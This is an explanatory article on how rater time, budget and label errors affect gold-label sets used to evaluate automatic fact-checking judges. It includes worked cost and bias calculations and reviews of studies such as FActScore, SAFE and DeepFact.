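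Cecil and Freedman also rechecked part of MedExpert, an existing benchmark of medical chatbot answers that mostly had one annotator per response. They sent medical adjudicators 124 sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections that MedExpert treated as correct, and the adjudicators found errors in 51 of them (78%). Some of the errors were minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around a fetus), but a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards could have caused harm.

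The adjudicators also rejected 27 of the 59 recorded MedExpert errors that GPT-5 had not flagged. Cecil and Freedman caution that the recheck is not an audit of the benchmark, because their definition of an error was broader than MedExpert's. A broader definition could explain many of the 51 added errors, but it is harder to see how it would explain the 27 rejections.

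## What the added time costs a gold-label set

Longer checks, second raters and adjudicators all cost money, so a team that adds them on a fixed budget has to label fewer answers, which makes scores noisier. Hurried labels are usually a bigger problem, though, because they make a good judge look worse than it is, and labelling more answers doesn't reduce that error.

### The cost formula

The core of the cost is rater time:

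labelling cost = answers × raters per answer × minutes per answer × wage per minute

Bonuses and platform fees come on top, and the team has to throw some labels away. Review and training are separate:

total cost = (labelling cost + bonuses + platform fees) / share of labels kept + review + training

Suppose a team wants 1,000 answers, each checked by one rater for 15 minutes at $40 an hour. Labelling costs $10,000. An average bonus of $1 per answer, a 20% platform fee and a 10% discard rate bring that to about $14,700. Adjudicating doubtful answers adds $2,250 and training the raters adds $800, for a total of about $17,700. Doubling the time to 30 minutes raises this total by only 75%, because the bonuses, adjudication and training cost the same.

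The share of labels kept can affect cost more than the wage does. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, a much simpler task than fact-checking. Their labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers paid every worker and used only the more reliable workers' labels. This raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 per 100 for local students.

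### What recent projects paid

Niwa and colleagues published the most complete recent cost figures. They paid a Japanese annotation company $14,632 for 5,856 checks, three for each of 1,952 claims. That is $7.50 per claim, or about $86 per answer. The raters worked 294 hours, so the company charged about $50 per hour, including any share it kept. At that price, $10,000 would cover only 116 answers. The team also left out PDF documents because reading dozens of pages would have cost too much. This saved time but may have kept the raters from seeing some evidence.

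The time per item varied widely in other projects. Specialists in *DeepFact* took more than 400 hours to check 944 sentences from long AI-written research reports in their own fields. For *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of claims from model answers, people labelled about 350 claims an hour.

| Project | What one person checks | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepFact* | A sentence from a research report, including later reviews | About 25 minutes | Not published |
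| Niwa and colleagues | A claim, using up to ten supplied web pages | 3 minutes | $2.50 |
| Kasner and colleagues | A short text, against its source data | 129 seconds | $0.50 |
| *MUCH* | A claim | About 10 seconds | Not published |

Ten seconds may be enough to compare a claim with a reference already on the screen, but not to search for one. A price per claim therefore means little unless the project also reports what the rater had to do.

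Labelling with language models is far cheaper than paying people. Labelling all of *MUCH* by hand would have taken about 100 hours, so its creators had models do it for about $50. Kasner and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 texts costs about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. But model-generated labels, like labels that raters copy from a chatbot, would favour judges that make the same mistakes as the model that produced them.

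### Two older prices, $4 and $0.19

Many discussions of cost still start from two figures more than two years old. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) paid freelancers $4 to check each AI-written biography against Wikipedia. The freelancers had fact-checking experience, passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. At those wages, $4 buys 10 to 16 minutes, or roughly 14 to 36 seconds per fact, since the biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model. A second person checked only 10% of the biographies. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) paid $2 for similar work on a paragraph of about 21 facts, which took three to five minutes.

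The second figure comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), which introduced an automatic judge called SAFE. SAFE splits an answer into facts and checks each one with Google searches, at a cost of $0.19 per answer. Wei and colleagues compared its labels with the $4 human labels from *FActScore*. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that the two sets of labels agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and that SAFE was right in 76% of a sample of 100 disagreements.

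Wei and colleagues decided who was right by re-labelling those 100 facts themselves using the whole web, while the original raters had used only Wikipedia. Some of the raters' "mistakes" may therefore have been correct under their instructions. Min and colleagues checked 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web. The sample also included no facts on which SAFE and the raters agreed, so we can't tell from it how often both were wrong.

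Still, if the sample was typical, SAFE was right and the raters wrong on about 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% in dispute), which is a lot for a gold-label set. The raters were experienced and reasonably well paid by industry standards, so the critic Gary Marcus underrated them when he suggested on Twitter that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The few seconds they had for each fact and the single source they could use seem at least as likely to explain their errors.

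Later work also found that SAFE was cheap because its checks were superficial. It reads search snippets rather than full pages, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how misleading snippets led it to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. In *FASTFACT*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that snippets averaged 24 words and full pages about 7,000. Answers have also become longer, averaging 465 words in *FASTFACT* compared with 111 to 155 in *FActScore*, so $4 would now cover a much smaller part of a typical answer.

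### What $10,000 buys

At $40 an hour, a wage between what GlobalLogic pays and what reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily earn, $10,000 pays for 250 hours of checking. Before any other costs, that is enough to check 3,000 answers at 5 minutes each, 1,000 at 15 minutes or 500 at 30.

Suppose the team uses these answers to test an automatic judge, and that one answer in five contains exactly one error while the rest contain none. The judge catches 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. Raters never mark a correct answer as wrong, and their recall follows the search model with the same illustrative values as before, so they find 37%, 68% or 78% of the errors. The judge is as likely to catch an error that the raters missed as one they found.

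The team wants to know the judge's false-positive rate, the share of correct answers it flags. The team doesn't know which answers are correct, so it uses the ones that raters labelled correct. These include every wrong answer the raters missed, and the judge flags 90% of those.

| | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers checked | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 200 | 100 |
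| Wrong answers that raters find | 223 | 135 | 78 |
| Wrong answers that raters miss | 377 | 65 | 22 |
| Answers that raters label correct | 2,777 | 865 | 422 |
| Judge's flags among those | 459 | 98 | 40 |
| Measured false-positive rate | 16.5% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Standard error | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

In the first column, the judge flags 120 of the 2,400 answers that really are correct and 339 of the 377 incorrect answers that raters missed. The team counts all 459 as the judge's mistakes, although the judge was right about nearly three-quarters of them.

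In general, let e be the share of answers with an error, R the raters' recall, s the share of wrong answers that the judge catches and f its true false-positive rate. Then

measured false-positive rate = [(1 − e)f + e(1 − R)s] / (1 − eR)

The numerator is the judge's real false positives plus the errors that raters missed and the judge caught. The denominator is the share of answers that raters labelled correct. If R is 1, the result is f, as it should be.

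The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers that raters labelled as correct. It measures how much the rate would vary if the team drew new samples and labelled them the same way. Missed errors would raise the rate in every sample, so the standard error doesn't reflect them. This is why the worst labels give the smallest standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15.2% to 17.9% with five-minute checks and from 6.6% to 12.2% with half-hour checks. Neither interval contains the true rate of 5%, but the half-hour interval comes much closer.

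Raising the budget to $100,000 would reduce the five-minute team's standard error to 0.2 points, but the team would still measure 16.5%. More time would only partly fix the problem, because these raters can never find more than 80% of the errors. However long they took, the measured rate would stay at about 9.0% or above.

### When shorter checks are the better buy

The opposite is true of the judge's own recall, which five-minute checks measure best. Under the same assumptions, the judge flags 90% of the wrong answers that raters find, whatever the time limit, so the team measures recall correctly at any limit. Five-minute checks have the smallest standard error, 2.0 points against 3.4 for half-hour checks, because they turn up 223 wrong answers instead of 78.

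This depends on the judge and the raters missing different errors. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the errors that five-minute raters find but only 50% of those they miss, because both have trouble with plausible errors. The team would still measure a recall of 90%, but the true recall would be 65%. The measured false-positive rate would fall to 11.1%, so the judge would look better because it misses many of the same errors as the raters.

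Short checks can also be better for ranking judges. Suppose a second judge catches the same 90% of errors but wrongly flags 8% of correct answers instead of 5%. Errors that raters miss raise both judges' measured false-flag rates by about the same amount. If the judges' mistakes are independent, five-minute checks give a measured gap of 2.6 points with a standard error of about 1.0. Half-hour checks give a gap of 2.8 points but a standard error of 2.1, so the team could easily pick the wrong judge by chance.

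However, if the judges differ in how many errors they catch, the bias hurts the better one more. In an extreme case, a judge that never flags anything has a true accuracy of 80%, compared with 94% for the judge in the example. Against five-minute labels, the judge that flags nothing scores 92.6% and the better one scores 84.0%. Against half-hour labels, they score 84.4% and 90.5%, which is the correct order.

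A team with very little money might also prefer short checks, because random error matters more than bias in a small sample. In this example, that holds only for budgets below about $130, which pays for about 40 five-minute checks or six or seven half-hour ones.

### What corrected labels did to published scores

Bad labels have changed both scores and rankings in real test sets. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four sets in which people had judged whether one text was consistent with another. They had the large models GPT-4 and PaLM2 label 160 examples from each set. Where the models' labels differed from the originals, two of the researchers re-labelled the examples without seeing either label.

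The share of labels found to be wrong ranged from 6.2% in the best set to 21.2% in the worst. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. A smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. The models were ranked by ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a consistent text higher than an inconsistent one. GPT-4's ROC AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while DeBERTa-v3's fell from 0.84 to 0.80. DeBERTa-v3 had trained on other examples from the same sets with their original labels, so it may have learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

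The selection favoured GPT-4 and PaLM2, because the researchers re-labelled only examples on which these two models together disagreed with the original label. Every correction therefore moved the labels towards the models' answers. Llama 3 had no part in the selection but also improved, from 0.75 to 0.86. This suggests that the effect was real, though different models can make the same mistakes.

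The re-labelling was hard to do alone. The two researchers agreed on 75.7% of the examples before discussing them. Of the changes they made afterwards, 69.3% were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one had found an error that the other had missed. Untrained crowd workers did much worse. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

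Newer studies show a similar pattern. Seo and colleagues avoided the selection problem by excluding from the comparison the four models that had flagged suspicious labels. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous examples, the macro F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, overtaking MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, which rose from 73.4 to 81.2. *DeepFact* re-examined cases where its judge disagreed with the labels in two older sets. The judge's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from model answers. Those estimates could hardly have fallen, because *DeepFact* didn't re-examine the labels its judge agreed with.

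### Long checks on a random subset

A team can save money by labelling most answers cheaply and giving a random subset a long check. The subset shows how far the cheap labels are off on average, and the team subtracts that error from the overall result. Statisticians call one version of this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the case where the cheap labels come from an automatic judge:

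corrected share = share flagged in the large set − average of (judge's label − human label) in the subset

A label is 1 if the answer contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the judge from the example flags 22% of 10,000 answers. Raters then spend half an hour checking each of 500 other answers, chosen at random, and find errors in 15.6% of them. The judge flags 22% of those 500 too, which is 6.4 points too high by the raters' standard. Subtracting 6.4 points from the judge's 22% for the 10,000 answers gives a corrected share of 15.6%.

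The raters alone would have produced the same figure, but less precisely. The standard error is 1.6 points with the 500 human labels and 1.4 with the judge's labels added. Getting the same improvement from raters alone would take about 160 more half-hour checks and cost $3,200. The savings increase with the judge's accuracy, and a poor judge can make the estimate worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a judge corrected with human labels gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone only under some conditions.

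*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the corrected estimate provably unbiased, which is true only if the human labels are right. In the example, 20% of answers contain an error, but the corrected estimate is 15.6% because raters given half an hour miss the rest. With five-minute checks on the subset, it would be 7.4%. The method therefore makes long checks more worthwhile, because errors in a few hundred labels carry over to thousands of others.

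The same approach works when hurried raters supply the cheap labels. It can also correct a judge's false-positive rate, if the team separately corrects the number of answers labelled correct and the number of those the judge flagged. The subset has to be random, because if the team picks suspicious answers, the average error in the subset will be larger than in the rest.

The subset also can't be tiny. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few human labels, and its software requires at least 15. That minimum is very low for studying factual errors, since 15 answers would contain only three wrong ones in this example.

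### Extra time only for disputed answers

Another option is to check every answer briefly and spend the remaining time where the rater and a model disagree. Seo and colleagues did this with existing labels, inspecting only the suspicious fifth of their examples at about four minutes each, which cut the work from about 117 hours per person to 23.

*DeepFact* has the best figures on what such reviews add. Experts first checked 621 claims without help. In three later rounds, they reviewed only claims where a model disagreed with the current label, and compared the model's evidence with the reasons already recorded. The team measured accuracy on 143 hidden claims with known answers.

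| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pass | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First review | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second review | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third review | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The reviews took about half as much time as the first pass and added 30 points of accuracy. The experts also saw evidence that a model had found, and the models got stronger each round, so the extra time does not explain the whole gain. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so the result mostly measures how many errors the experts caught and is a weak measure of false alarms.

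The team also calculated how accurate the labels would have been if the experts had reviewed only some of the disputes, chosen at random. Accuracy would have reached 89.5% if they had reviewed three-quarters of the disputes in each round, almost as high as with all of them, and 76.2% if they had reviewed a quarter.

This approach looks like good value in the $10,000 example. For about $9,700, the team could give 2,000 answers a five-minute check, then have raters spend another 15 minutes on each of the roughly 306 answers that they accepted and the judge flagged. If the extra minutes follow the same search curve, the measured false-positive rate would be 10.2%, about the same as spending 20 minutes on all 2,000 answers, which would cost $26,700.

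But the judge's measured recall would rise to about 95%, above its true 90%, because the second stage finds only errors that the judge flagged. Errors that both missed stay hidden. To estimate how many there are, the team can give the same extra 15 minutes to a random sample of the answers that both accepted. In this example, only about 1.6% of those answers would contain an error, so a sample of 150 would include two or three. That is too few for a precise estimate, but a sample of this size would be enough to expose a serious problem.

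The approach also depends on the model's disputes being useful. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used a model to choose which items people should re-label in two sets of logic problems. This relied on models rarely flagging correct items, and the paper recommends checking that this holds on a small sample before using the method with a new model or dataset.

### Finding where the curve flattens

A team can also run a pilot to find the time limit beyond which raters catch few additional errors. The pilot needs answers with known errors, preferably real ones, and some error-free answers to measure false alarms. All of these answers should resemble those in the main set in length and subject.

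The team then has different raters check each answer, each with a randomly assigned limit of 5, 15 or 30 minutes. Every rater should work under all three limits in random order, so that practice doesn't favour one of them, and should never see the same answer twice. Raters must work until time is up, or many will stop early, as they did in the timing experiments. The team records recall and false alarms separately for each limit. It can also record when raters flag each error, but those times can't replace testing the shorter limits, since raters with 30 minutes may start more slowly than raters with 5.

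Suppose the pilot uses 40 answers, of which 30 contain two known errors each and ten contain none. Checking each answer once under every limit takes 2,000 minutes and costs about $1,330. With 60 errors per limit, the team would easily detect the rise in recall from 37% at 5 minutes to 68% at 15 minutes. It could not reliably detect the further rise to 78% at 30 minutes, because the standard error of that difference is about 8 points.

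It is easy to stop adding time too soon, because a small pilot will often find no significant difference between 15 and 30 minutes even when the longer check finds many more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, the team would need about 300 known errors under each of the two limits. Even with two errors in every answer, that would cost about $4,500, nearly half the budget. A smaller pilot can still rule out limits that are far too short, but the team should report the range of gains consistent with its results instead of concluding that extra time finds no more errors.

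The team can estimate the gain from a longer limit by putting the pilot's recall figures into the formula for the false-positive rate. In the example, going from 30 minutes to 60 would cut the sample from 500 answers to 250. The measured rate would fall only from 9.4% to 9.1%, while its standard error would rise from 1.4 points to 2.0. At that point, the team would get more from spending the money on better sources or a second rater.
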